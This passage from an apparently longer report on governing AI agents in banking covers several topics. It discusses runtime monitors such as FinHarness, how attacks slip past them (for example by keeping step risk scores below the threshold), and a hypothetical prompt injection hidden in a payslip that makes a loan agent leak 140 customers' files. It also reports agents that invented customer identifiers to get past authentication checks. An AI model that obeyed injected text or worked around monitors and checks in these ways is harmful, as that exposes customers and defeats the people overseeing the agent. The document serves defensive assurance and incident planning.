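|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' accountability | A named owner | Who approved the agent, on what evidence, and who can stop it | What counts as "reasonable steps" to prevent harm |
| Consumer Duty | Hazards to customers, monitoring and remedies | Rates of missed bills and fees, with separate figures for vulnerable customers | How many wrong payments are too many |
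| Operational resilience | Incident plan and a limit on disruption | How customers' bills get paid if the agent stops | What to do about an agent that keeps running but makes mistakes |
| Model risk management | Tests and approval of the model | Results from before launch and after each update | How to validate a model that another company controls |
| Rules on outside suppliers | A map of dependencies and controls on them | Which companies provide the model, the cloud service and the payment connection | Facts that a supplier keeps to itself |

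The Consumer Duty requires a firm to avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. The word "foreseeable" makes the duty useful for finding hazards, because a bank can hardly argue that a harm was unexpected if its own tests showed the agent causing it, for example by paying bills from money a customer had saved for tax.

Under the operational resilience rules, a firm must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service. Of the firm's duties, this is the closest to a numerical acceptance limit, but it only covers interruptions. For example, a bank might decide that customers can manage without automatic bill payments for a day. That limit doesn't help it judge an agent that works all day but sends one payment in 500 to the wrong company.

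The five duties also don't require the bank to state in a single claim which tasks, customers and versions it considers safe, or to give an argument that links the evidence to that claim. This matters most when several departments each do their own part. Suppose the consumer team tested the agent when its payment limit was £50, and the payments team later raised the limit to £200. The resilience team planned for staff to pay bills by hand, but it made that plan when the service had only 400 customers, and there are now 40,000. Each department has a document that was right when it was written, but nobody has evidence for the service the bank runs now.

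The law firm Kennedys points out in *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* that governance rules require clear ownership and defined routes for escalating risks. A senior manager could use the authority that comes with ownership to demand one document combining the evidence. The document would also protect the manager, who may have to explain the decision to the FCA two years later.

### When the supplier can change the model

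The bank rents the agent's model from an AI company. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026) said that firms must properly map and govern their dependencies on model providers. Mapping them is fairly easy, but governing them is harder because the supplier can replace or adjust the model, and the bank remains responsible for what the agent does afterwards.

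The bank can test each new version on the bank's own tasks. Suppose it keeps 2,000 past requests for which it knows the correct action, and runs the old and new versions on all of them. The old version mishandles 10 and the new one mishandles 20. Both mishandle the same 6 requests, so those 6 don't help the bank tell which version is better. Of the 18 requests that only one version mishandles, the old version mishandles 4 and the new one 14.

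If the two versions were equally reliable, each of these 18 requests would be as likely to go against one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 14 going against the new version would be:

(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.015

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 14, 15, 16, 17 or all 18 could go against the new version. A probability of 1.5% is good evidence that the new version is worse, even though that version would still pass a test that required 98% accuracy. If the agent handles a million requests a month, raising its error rate from 0.5% to 1% adds 5,000 mistakes a month. The bank should also run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update.

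This comparison is possible only if the old version is still available. The bank therefore needs several things from its contract:

- A fixed model version for a stated period, with notice before the supplier withdraws it.
- An overlap of several weeks in which the bank can run both versions.
- Notice of changes to anything around the model that affects its answers, such as safety filters or a fallback model.
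- Prompt warning of security flaws and serious failures that the supplier learns about from other customers.
- The names of the companies on which the supplier itself depends, and permission to share test results and incident records with regulators.

A large bank may get all of this, but a small building society may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It could instead download a model and run it on its own computers, which would keep the version from changing, but it would then have to maintain the safeguards itself.

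Even with a very good contract, a bank will not know everything about the model it uses. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the FCA's view that firms should understand where training data comes from, what its limitations are and how a model drifts. A bank can do this for a credit model trained on its own loans, but probably not fully for a general-purpose model whose developer does not disclose all the training data. The bank also cannot be sure that a new version has no faults in situations it did not test.

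It can make the agent's safety depend less on those facts. As with the insurance agent, a limit in the payment system applies whichever model is running. But a limit on each payment does not cap the total loss when one update reaches every customer at once. If 100,000 customers use the bill agent and a fault makes it pay one £150 bill twice for each of them, an extra £15 million leaves their accounts, even though no payment exceeds £200. If the bank had first given the new version to 1,000 customers, the same fault would have taken an extra £150,000. A staged release like this requires the bank, not the supplier, to control when each customer moves to the new version.

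UK law also allows regulators to supervise some suppliers directly, once the Treasury has designated them as critical third parties. The Treasury Committee wants the Treasury to designate major AI providers. Regulators can impose conditions on a designated supplier that breaks their rules, or ban it from serving UK firms. A ban would be an awkward penalty because every bank that used the supplier would also lose its model. An AI company that is not designated may have little direct contact with the FCA, which is not responsible for the wider oversight of model providers.

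### The Dubai paper on delegated authority

The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates firms in the city's international financial centre, has examined what happens when banks delegate authority to agents. It worked with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative on *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper on cyber resilience that draws on public information up to 23 October 2026. The paper states that it is neither policy nor a signal of future requirements.

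Its analysis centres on the deployed system, including what the system can access and which critical operations it can affect. The controls on authority start from a distinction between an agent's capability, access and intended authority. For the bill agent, capability is what the model could do with suitable tools, access is what its login lets it reach, and intended authority is the task the bank means it to do, paying household bills. If the login also allows the agent to close savings accounts, its access is wider than its intended authority, and only the model's good behaviour prevents it from closing them.

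Narrowing the login would solve that problem, but the paper also includes a question about whether a firm controls outcomes as well as permitted actions. The bill agent is allowed to move money out of savings and pay known companies. It could make twelve such payments in a week, each within its limits, and leave the customer unable to pay the tax bill. To prevent this, the bank needs a rule about the result, such as a minimum savings balance that the customer chooses.

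Authority is one of four dimensions in the paper. The others are:

- **Speed:** whether a firm can close a weakness before an attacker uses it.
- **Reach:** whether it understands dependencies beyond its direct suppliers.
- **Trust:** whether it has a reliable basis for continuing to operate and for recovering.

Examining reach reveals a weakness in many backup plans. A bank might pay a second AI company for a reserve model and later discover that both companies use the same cloud service, so a failure of that service would stop both models. The paper also warns that defensive actions can protect one institution but worsen disruption for others. For example, if ten banks switched off their bill-payment agents on the same morning, their customers would all try to pay by phone or in an app, and some of the companies waiting for payment would run short of cash.

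The paper also includes completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes as part of recovery. If staff stop the bill agent halfway through a task, it may have emptied a savings account without yet paying the mortgage. The bank then has to find every such case and check its transaction records before it restarts the service. If the incident plan covers only switching the agent off, those customers are left to discover the problem themselves.

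### Supervisors in the United States and Europe

American and European supervisors have been pressing banks on different parts of the problem. In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people familiar with the matter, that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they use Chinese technology or use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

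According to the same report, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Supervisors feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected, and a senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. EU banks must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

An American supervisor might therefore ask whether the bank can stop the bill agent, while a European one might ask how customers will pay their bills the next day. A safety case should answer both questions, and the answers depend on each other, since staff will hesitate to stop an agent if they have no other way to do its work. The reported questions are not a shared standard, though, and an international bank could answer each supervisor well without writing down why its agent is safe.

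### Whether the existing rules are enough

The FCA says it can rely on existing rules because they concern outcomes and apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rathi argues that legislation will never keep up with AI. Mills also concluded that the current framework is a strong foundation, although he expects agents to strain parts of it. TheCityUK, an industry group, reports in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some of its members worry that clarifications will become prescriptive rules. Safety engineers have seen that happen, as the complaints about tick-box safety cases after the Nimrod accident show.

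Other members of TheCityUK would welcome examples for particular situations, especially where a service depends on a long chain of suppliers or on unregulated technology companies. Firms also told the Mills Review that they need to know what "reasonable steps" means for a senior manager. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, says that it becomes harder to determine who is responsible as AI starts to act on people's behalf.

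The disagreement is largely about how much a bank must establish before launch. Monitoring outcomes works well when harm builds up slowly and the bank can put it right. If the bill agent chooses a slightly worse savings rate, the bank can notice after a month and refund the difference. Monitoring is much less useful against a faulty update that empties thousands of accounts within hours. The bank needs evidence in advance to guard against that kind of failure, and outcome-based rules do not specify how much.

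The stronger argument is therefore for matching documented assurance to what the agent can do. An agent that can send customers' money to other people should have a safety case, with a stated limit on wrong payments and a rule for repeating the tests after an update, while one that drafts letters for staff to check hardly needs one. The FCA could ask for this under existing duties, using Mills's distinction between actions that are easy to reverse and those that are not. It would still have to avoid prescribing a template so detailed that banks fill it in without thinking.

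The AI Lab could reduce testing costs by assessing widely used models once and sharing the results, so that fifty banks need not repeat the same basic tests. Each bank would still have to test its own agent, because the Lab would not know details such as whether the bank's login also opens savings accounts.

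## Monitoring an agent while it works: the FinHarness experiment

Mills wants financial firms to put more weight on live monitoring. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes runtime monitoring software that checks a financial agent's actions as it works, and reports how well the software stopped simulated attacks. In a safety case, FinHarness would be one control, and the experiment would be evidence only for the claim that the control stops most harmful actions without stopping too much legitimate work.

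### How FinHarness checks each step

A request monitor uses fixed rules, not a language model, to score each user message between 0 and 1. A request to look something up scores low, and a request to override a control scores higher. Amounts above 100,000 yuan and risky products add to the score. Signs of pressure or of an injected instruction raise it to 0.85 whatever else the message contains. The monitor also compares each message with earlier ones. If a user cites an approval code that nobody issued, or suddenly claims that the system is in test mode, the high score lasts for the rest of the conversation. Scores for weaker suspicions fall by 30% with each new message.

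A separate tool monitor scores each tool call before it runs. Its rules cover how powerful the tool is, whether the values in the call look unusual, what the agent has found out so far, and whether the steps come in a sensible order. A call to change a critical record scores at least 0.6 if the agent hasn't verified anything first.

FinHarness takes the higher of the two scores as the risk of the step, then adds up the risk scores of the last five steps. If the total exceeds 1.0, a stronger AI model (GPT-4o) judges the proposed call. Otherwise, a cheaper one (GPT-4o mini) does. The judge receives the call, at most two relevant earlier steps and a list of the rules the case has triggered. If the verdict is "safe", the call goes ahead, and if it is "unsafe", FinHarness blocks the call. If the verdict is "uncertain", FinHarness adds the evidence to the agent's input, and the agent can refuse,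 change its plan, ask a human or carry on.

In one attack, a user asked for approval of a 20-million-yuan invoice for vague consulting services. Each of the agent's five steps scored only 0.22, but the total rose from 0.88 after four steps to 1.10 after five, so the stronger judge examined the last one. The agent then received the evidence and passed the case to a human. When only the cheaper judge was used, it found nothing decisive in any step, and the attack succeeded.

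### What the experiment found

The attacks come from the test set in *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It simulates 31 financial workflows, including lending, insurance and checks for money laundering, with databases that the agent can change. Testers can therefore check whether an attack altered a record instead of relying on what the agent wrote. Jia and colleagues ran each of 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests once. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

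| Protection | Successful attacks (of 107) | Legitimate requests approved (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 41 | 44 |
| Cheaper judge at every step | 28 | 38 |
| Stronger judge at every step | 19 | 39 |
| FinHarness | 16 | 42 |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 9 | 40 |
| Adapted version of InferAct, another monitor | 1 | 9 |

FinHarness cut the share of successful attacks from 38.3% to 15.0%, and the agent approved only two fewer legitimate requests. But even without a monitor, the agent approved just 44 of the 107 legitimate requests, too few to be useful to a bank. We therefore can't infer much from the small loss about how FinHarness would affect an agent that handles most requests properly. InferAct stopped nearly every attack, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work.

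FinHarness is most usefully compared with the stronger judge working alone at every step. The judge alone let through 19 attacks and FinHarness let through 16, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.66). The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think FinHarness is safer than that simpler design. FinHarness did call the stronger judge less often, 138 times compared with 646 for the version of FinHarness that always uses it. Jia and colleagues did not measure spending, so the financial saving is unknown.

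The version that always uses the stronger judge let through nine attacks, while the same judge without the two monitors let through 19. This suggests that the monitors help, but the evidence is modest because the reported p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double it.

FinHarness sent about 20% of steps to the stronger judge, in legitimate cases and attacks alike. Its scores identify risky kinds of action, but the judges still have to decide which of those actions are attacks.

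On a larger set of attacks, FinHarness let through six of the 24 that used direct instructions, while the cheaper judge alone let through two. In one of the six, a user asked the agent to "correct" the amount in an audit finding, citing a data entry error. The cheaper judge approved the change, and the stronger judge then approved three more steps because the attacker's explanation made them look routine.

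Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for a programming agent that avoids part of this problem. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. That would not have helped with the audit record, where the explanation came from the user. Anthropic's monitor treats the user's messages as the source of permission, but in a bank the user may be the one trying to steal.

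### Why a payment needs a check in advance

Jia and colleagues also tried running the judges just after each tool call. With the stronger judge alone, successful attacks rose from 19 to 41, the same as with no judge. With FinHarness, they rose from 16 to 21. The judge could still warn the agent about its next step, but it could not undo a tool call that had already run.

The advantage of late checks was that the judges could see what each tool returned, and the agent approved more legitimate requests (50, compared with 42 with FinHarness). A bank could reasonably use a late check when its agent looks up an exchange rate, but a late check on a payment would happen after the money had left the account. A review at the end of the whole task comes later still, when the recipient may already have moved the money on.

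*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of ways to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour. Checking a whole plan in advance gives the strongest assurance, but it requires a finished plan, and most agents decide what to do as they go. A monitor that checks each action works for these agents, but it cannot examine actions they have not yet proposed. The survey found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

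### Harm that no single action reveals

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows how much such checks can miss. Huang examined 456 recorded runs in which an agent, using a Claude model from early 2025, handled support requests for a simulated phone company. The benchmark's scoring, which is based mainly on the result, failed 231 of them. Checking the full records against the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407.

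One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line after it had read that the contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent restored the line anyway in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. Restoring a line is usually harmless, so a monitor that checked only that tool call would have had no evidence of a violation.

In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer there was plenty left. It then sold them another gigabyte for $2. It broke no rules, because it had checked the usage and the price as required, but it ignored what it had found. A bank's bill-payment agent could make the same mistake by reading that a direct debit covers the gas bill and then paying the bill anyway. The payment might be £60 to a familiar company, within every limit the bank had set.

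Huang also trained a simple monitor to predict which runs the benchmark would score as failures. It caught 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 forbidden restorations, because it had learned from the benchmark's scores, which mostly counted those as successes. A bank that trained a monitor on customer complaints would have the same difficulty with harms that customers don't notice.

Software can often enforce a written rule. Huang replayed the 30 restorations through a gate that kept a record of the ended contract, and the gate rejected all of them. This works only if every relevant call passes through the gate, and a gate can't make an agent perform a check it has skipped. The 49 runs that no method flagged may still contain harm, because Huang's list had only 20 rules.

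FinHarness considers more than a single action, but it mostly looks back only five steps. An attacker who kept every step's score at or below 0.20 would never trigger the stronger judge, however long the task lasted. Jia and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the scoring rules.

### What the agent does after a block

A blocked agent usually keeps trying to finish its task. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents. When it blocked one route, the agents tried others, and some invented customer identifiers to get past an authentication check. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

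The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures, so Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. They also describe Agent-C, a system that offers the agent a permitted action in place of the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and slightly increased the amount of useful work. The effect of forbidding an action may therefore depend heavily on what the agent can do instead.

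A bank should at least count repeated attempts. Anthropic's programming agent stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. For an agent that can pay people, even three attempts to guess an account holder's identity would be too many.

### From a test set to a bank

The choice of model can matter more than the monitor. On FinVault, with no added defence, attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 6.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. A bank therefore can't tell from FinHarness's results with GPT-4o mini how much FinHarness would add to a better model. Monitoring may still be worthwhile, since Yang and colleagues found that at least one of eight attack methods worked on 26% of the weaknesses they tested in Claude Haiku 4.5. Real criminals can also study a bank's defences and adapt, which a fixed set of test attacks doesn't capture.

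Another difference is how often attacks occur. Half of the cases in the FinHarness experiment were attacks. Suppose a bank's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

harmful calls caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

On a typical day, the monitor flags nine or ten harmful calls and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. It misses one harmful call every two days. At three minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take about 50 hours a day, or the full working time of seven people. To make half of the alerts real, the bank would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

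Most of the FinHarness request monitor's flags would be wrong if attacks were rare. In the experiment, it flagged 53 of the 107 attacks before the agent had used any tools, and only three of the legitimate requests, so 95% of its flags were correct. At the same rates, with ten attacks among 100,000 requests, it would flag five attacks and about 2,800 legitimate requests. FinHarness's judges also labelled 5% of steps in legitimate cases unsafe, which would mean about 5,000 wrongly blocked actions among 100,000 tool calls.

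Anthropic tested its monitor on real work by its own staff. It counted false alarms across 10,000 tool calls and misses across 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower check reconsiders only what the filter flags. The table applies Anthropic's rates to the imaginary bank.

| Monitor | Harmless calls flagged | Harmful calls missed | False alarms a day at the bank | Harmful calls caught, of 10 |
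|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 8,500 | 9.3 |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 400 | 8.3 |

The slower check removes about 8,100 false alarms a day, but the bank catches one fewer harmful call. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the call can do. It might be acceptable for changes of address but not for large transfers. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

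### Connecting the monitor to the safety case

Even a monitor that works well can leave the safety case out of date. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 review of ways to validate agents, found that most monitoring papers describe local safeguards without linking the results to requirements and records that an auditor could use. Safety performance indicators supply that link. They come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles (Herd and Heinemann, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*). Under that standard, a measurement that crosses its limit counts as evidence against the corresponding claim in the safety case.

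The bank also has to decide beforehand what will happen when an indicator crosses its limit. The table does this for the bill agent.

| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one payment in 10,000 is wrong | Wrong payments confirmed in a day | 4 | **Review:** staff examine the trajectories |
| At most one payment in 10,000 is wrong | Wrong payments confirmed in a day | 6 | **Restrict:** customers approve every payment above £50 |
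| The agent pays only companies the customer has paid before | Payments to other companies | 1 | **Stop:** staff take over |
| The monitor catches at least 90% of harmful tool calls | Share of planted harmful calls it flags each week | Below 90% | **Restrict:** customers approve every payment above £50 |

Suppose the agent makes 20,000 payments a day and tests before launch found one mistake in 20,000. The bank should then expect about one wrong payment a day. If mistakes occur independently, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of four or more in a day is 1.9%. If four mistakes trigger a review, the bank would hold about seven unnecessary reviews a year, which seems tolerable. The chance of six or more is about 0.06%, so if six trigger a restriction, the bank would restrict the agent unnecessarily only once every four or five years.

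Suppose an update raises the error rate to one in 4,000, or five wrong payments a day. The chance of a review is 73% on the first day and 93% within two days. A slower decline, to perhaps three mistakes a day, could stay below the daily limit for a while, so the bank should also start a review if it finds more than the 60 mistakes the claim allows in 30 days. The same indicators can help the bank decide whether to keep an update under the continuous change pattern used in the tender case.

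Confirmed mistakes are a lagging indicator, in UL 4600's terms, because they appear after the harm, and a customer may take weeks to notice a wrong payment. The number of payments the monitor blocks is a leading indicator, which can warn the bank earlier. But a sudden fall in blocked payments could mean that the agent has improved or that the monitor has stopped working. The planted calls help the bank tell which, and it would run them on a copy of the system so that no money moves. Staff should also examine a random sample of the payments the monitor allowed, much as Utah plans to sample prescription renewals.

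Herd and Heinemann go further and update a numerical level of confidence in each claim. They tried this on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulation. With ordinary counting, one wrong payment after 10,000 correct ones hardly changes the average. Their method instead raises confidence gradually while the indicator stays within its limit and cuts it immediately after a breach. That suits safety work, but the confidence level is only as reliable as the indicator. Months without a recorded mistake should not raise confidence if mistakes would have gone unnoticed.

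Updating a safety case in this way also takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues warn that live systems can produce more evidence than people can process, and that the field has no agreed standards for the data behind live indicators. A bank would do better to start with a few indicators that its staff will act on.

The restrictions can also start before anything goes wrong. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting an agent whenever conditions move away from those its evidence covers. The system can permit fewer tools, require more frequent checkpoints, or hand over to a person. For example, if the payment network slowed down at the end of the month, the bill agent could lose permission to retry payments until the network recovered.

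### Who reads the alerts, and who approves the payments

The simplest answer to these difficulties is to have a person approve every action, which is known as keeping a "human in the loop". In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, questioned this approach and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Three months earlier, people in the industry had told the Bank of England that the approach was breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*).

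Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports these doubts with an experiment in which 1,053 paid programmers reviewed an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

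Having the testers check commands alongside the monitor would have helped very little. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, they would have refused about 16. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that contains the monitor. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to protect, so a bank's payment staff might well do better.

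Human approval still makes sense for irreversible actions. These are much rarer, so a reviewer has time to think. Anthropic's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions, although some may just have disliked the plan. A reviewer at a bank can also phone the customer and learn something that neither the agent nor the monitor could know. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes.

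Suppose a bank holds only payments above £5,000 to new accounts for staff to review, about 40 a day. At ten minutes each, one person can review them in less than seven hours, with time for some phone calls. For routine actions, the monitor can block a risky tool call and let the agent try a safer one, so staff see only repeated blocks and indicators that have crossed their limits.

The bank should test its reviewers the same way it tests the monitor, by occasionally adding a fake payment that they should refuse. If they approve most of the fakes, the bank cannot count their approval as a control in the safety case.

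## The first hours and days of an incident: a bank under EU law

Monitors and human reviewers both let some harmful actions through, so a safety case also needs an incident plan. In the hypothetical incident below, staff at an EU bank have to contain the damage while several legal deadlines run. EU law does not require the bank to produce a full safety case.

The bank uses an agent to handle applications for personal loans. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, assesses whether the applicant can afford the loan, emails people about missing documents, and pays out loans that staff have approved. The bank built the agent itself on a rented model.

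At 9:10 on Tuesday 8 December 2026, an applicant uploads a payslip containing text too small for a person to notice. The text says that auditors need copies of the other applications in the agent's queue, and gives three email addresses. Over the next hour the agent sends out the files of 140 customers, including bank statements and copies of passports. At 10:05 a filter on outgoing email raises an alert about the number of attachments. At 10:20 an employee opens two of the messages and realises that the agent is sending files to strangers.

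### Stopping the agent

Staff should first withdraw the agent's access to email, customer files and payments. They can revoke it in those systems, which will then reject the agent's tool calls even if it keeps following the stranger's instructions.

Withdrawing access at 10:24 does not bring back the emails. *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen* (Bartak, 2026) distinguishes four things people might mean by undoing an agent's work: cancelling an action, stopping later steps, restoring what the agent changed, and compensating for what can't be restored.

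The bank needs all four. Staff can cancel the twelve emails still waiting in the mail server's queue. Withdrawing the logins stops the later steps.

Restoring records takes more care. The agent has marked 30 applications as "under audit". Staff could remove the label by restoring the copies from 9:00, but that would also erase a colleague's 10:40 correction to one applicant's income. Bartak proposes having the system check the record's version as it writes the restored copy, so that the restore fails if anyone has changed the record since the agent did.

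The bank can only compensate for the emails that have already gone. It can warn the customers, pay for new passports, and ask the email providers to block the three accounts.

### Keeping the evidence

Before anyone repairs the agent, staff should copy the payslip, the trajectories, the agent's standing instructions, its stored memory and the settings of each tool. They should also ask the supplier to keep the exact model version available, because investigators may need to rerun the task to find the cause.

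This is another reason to cut off the agent's access from outside the agent. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions at 10:24 might stop the leak but lose the best evidence of why the agent obeyed the text in the payslip.

Under *Article 73* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a provider investigating a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples. The rule should not delay an emergency stop, because it restricts investigations and the Act separately requires deployers to suspend a system that presents a risk. Read strictly, though, it could discourage a bank from changing even a permission.

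### Finding unfinished and duplicated work

The agent was also paying out loans when staff stopped it. Its log contains an order to pay one customer €9,000, but no reply from the payment system. If an employee assumes the payment failed and sends it again, the customer may receive €18,000.

Bartak recommends recording an uncertain delivery as uncertain, checking with the service that was supposed to make it, and blocking automatic retries. For the loans, staff can compare the agent's log with the payment system's records.

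| Agent's log | Payment system's record | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Paid | Check the amount and the account |
| Order sent, no reply | Paid | Correct the log and do not pay again |
| Order sent, no reply | Nothing | Hold the payment until the payment service confirms that it never received the order |
| No order | Paid | Treat it as a possible unauthorised payment |

If the agent attaches a unique reference to each order, the payment system can also reject a second order with the same reference. The bank has to build this in beforehand, since nobody can add a reference to an order that has already been sent.

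### Working by hand and telling customers

The agent normally handles 300 applications a day, and the loan staff can handle 60. Without the agent, the backlog grows by 240 a day, so after five working days 1,200 people are waiting. Staff should start with customers whose loans the bank has approved but not paid out, because some of them have already promised the money to a builder or a car dealer.

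They should not reuse any credit assessment that the agent made after 9:10. As far as anyone knows on Tuesday morning, the hidden text contained only a request for files, but it may also have affected the agent's judgement.

The 140 customers need to know which of their documents the strangers have, how to replace a passport, and what kinds of fraud to expect. A message about a data leak looks much like a phishing email, so the bank should also post it in its app and let customers confirm it by phone. The bank should not wait to understand the cause before telling customers, because they can protect themselves without knowing it.

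### Deciding when to restart

With customers waiting, managers will want the agent back quickly. The research paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and its partners sets a higher goal than restarting a service. In what it calls trusted recovery, the firm restores critical operations with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records.

For the loan agent, this means issuing new logins in case the old ones have leaked, and using a known version of the model and every tool. Staff also have to search the agent's stored memory for the hidden instruction, since the agent may have saved it as a note about auditors and could follow it again on Thursday. They must also resolve every payment in doubt.

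The bank can restart the agent in stages. The insurance agent in the risk map was allowed to email only the address in the file it was working on, and the same limit would have stopped this leak. Once the bank has added that limit to its email system, the loan agent could return to reading documents and assessing applications, while staff send the emails and release the payments. The agent's named owner should decide when the agent gets each tool back, based on new tests that include hidden instructions. The manager responsible for the backlog should not make that decision alone.

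### The legal deadlines

Two laws already apply on that Tuesday. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers IT failures in finance, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The AI Act will later add a third reporting duty. Springlex's *Article 5 Time limits for the initial notification* (2025) reproduces DORA's deadlines. The table assumes that the bank classifies the leak as a major incident at 13:00 and sends its first DORA report at 16:30.

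| Duty | What starts the clock | Who reports to whom | Time limit | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: initial report | Classifying the incident as major, and becoming aware of it | Bank to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification and no later than 24 hours after awareness | Tuesday, 17:00 |
| DORA: intermediate report | Sending the initial report | Bank to its financial supervisor | 72 hours | Friday, 16:30 |
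| DORA: final report | Sending the intermediate report | Bank to its financial supervisor | One month | 11 January, if the bank sends the intermediate report on Friday |
| GDPR: breach report | Becoming aware of the breach | Bank to the data protection authority | 72 hours | Friday, 10:20 |
| GDPR: notice to people at high risk | Becoming aware of the breach | Bank to the 140 customers | Without undue delay | As soon as the bank knows who they are |
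| AI Act: serious incident | Becoming aware of the incident | Provider to the market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days | None until December 2027 |

Much depends on when the bank became "aware". That was probably at 10:20, when the employee discovered the incident, rather than at 10:05, when the alert arrived but nobody read it. If the alert had stayed unread until the evening, the bank would have had to explain to two authorities why nobody had looked at it.

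### Is the leak a major incident?

According to DORA Docs' *Incident classification*, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or crosses at least two thresholds, such as those for number of clients, duration and cost.

Lending is part of the bank's regulated business, so the leak probably affects critical services. It is less clear whether there was unauthorised access, but the better reading is that there was, because the attacker used the agent's login to reach files that no applicant is allowed to see. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the attacker uploaded a document through the bank's own website, as any applicant may, and an agent with a valid login sent the files.

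If the bank rejects that reading, it has to count the affected clients. The threshold is more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients. If the bank has 20,000 loan customers, 140 affected clients are only 0.7%. But Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* shows that the count also includes clients who could not use the service during the incident. Switching the agent off could therefore raise the count, and more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function crosses a separate threshold.

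That gives a manager who wants to avoid a report a reason to delay stopping the agent, although every extra minute exposes more customers. The bank can weaken this incentive by deciding in advance to report any successful prompt injection that releases customer data. A mistaken report does little harm, since the bank can later reclassify an incident that never met the thresholds.

### The breach of personal data

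The GDPR clearly requires the bank to report this incident. Strangers have received personal data, and the bank must tell the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Passport copies and bank statements are very useful to an identity thief, so the bank must tell the customers too. It can send the authority the facts it has by Friday and add the rest later.

The European Commission has proposed giving organisations 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach, and requiring reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, as Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports. The Council, which represents the member states, was still working on the text in May, and the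 proposal had not become law by August.

Under the change, the bank would still have to report, but it would have until Saturday morning. The change would matter more if the agent had sent one customer's loan reminder to a neighbour. Under current rules the bank might have to report that mistake to the authority, but under the proposal it probably would not.

### Article 73 and its start date

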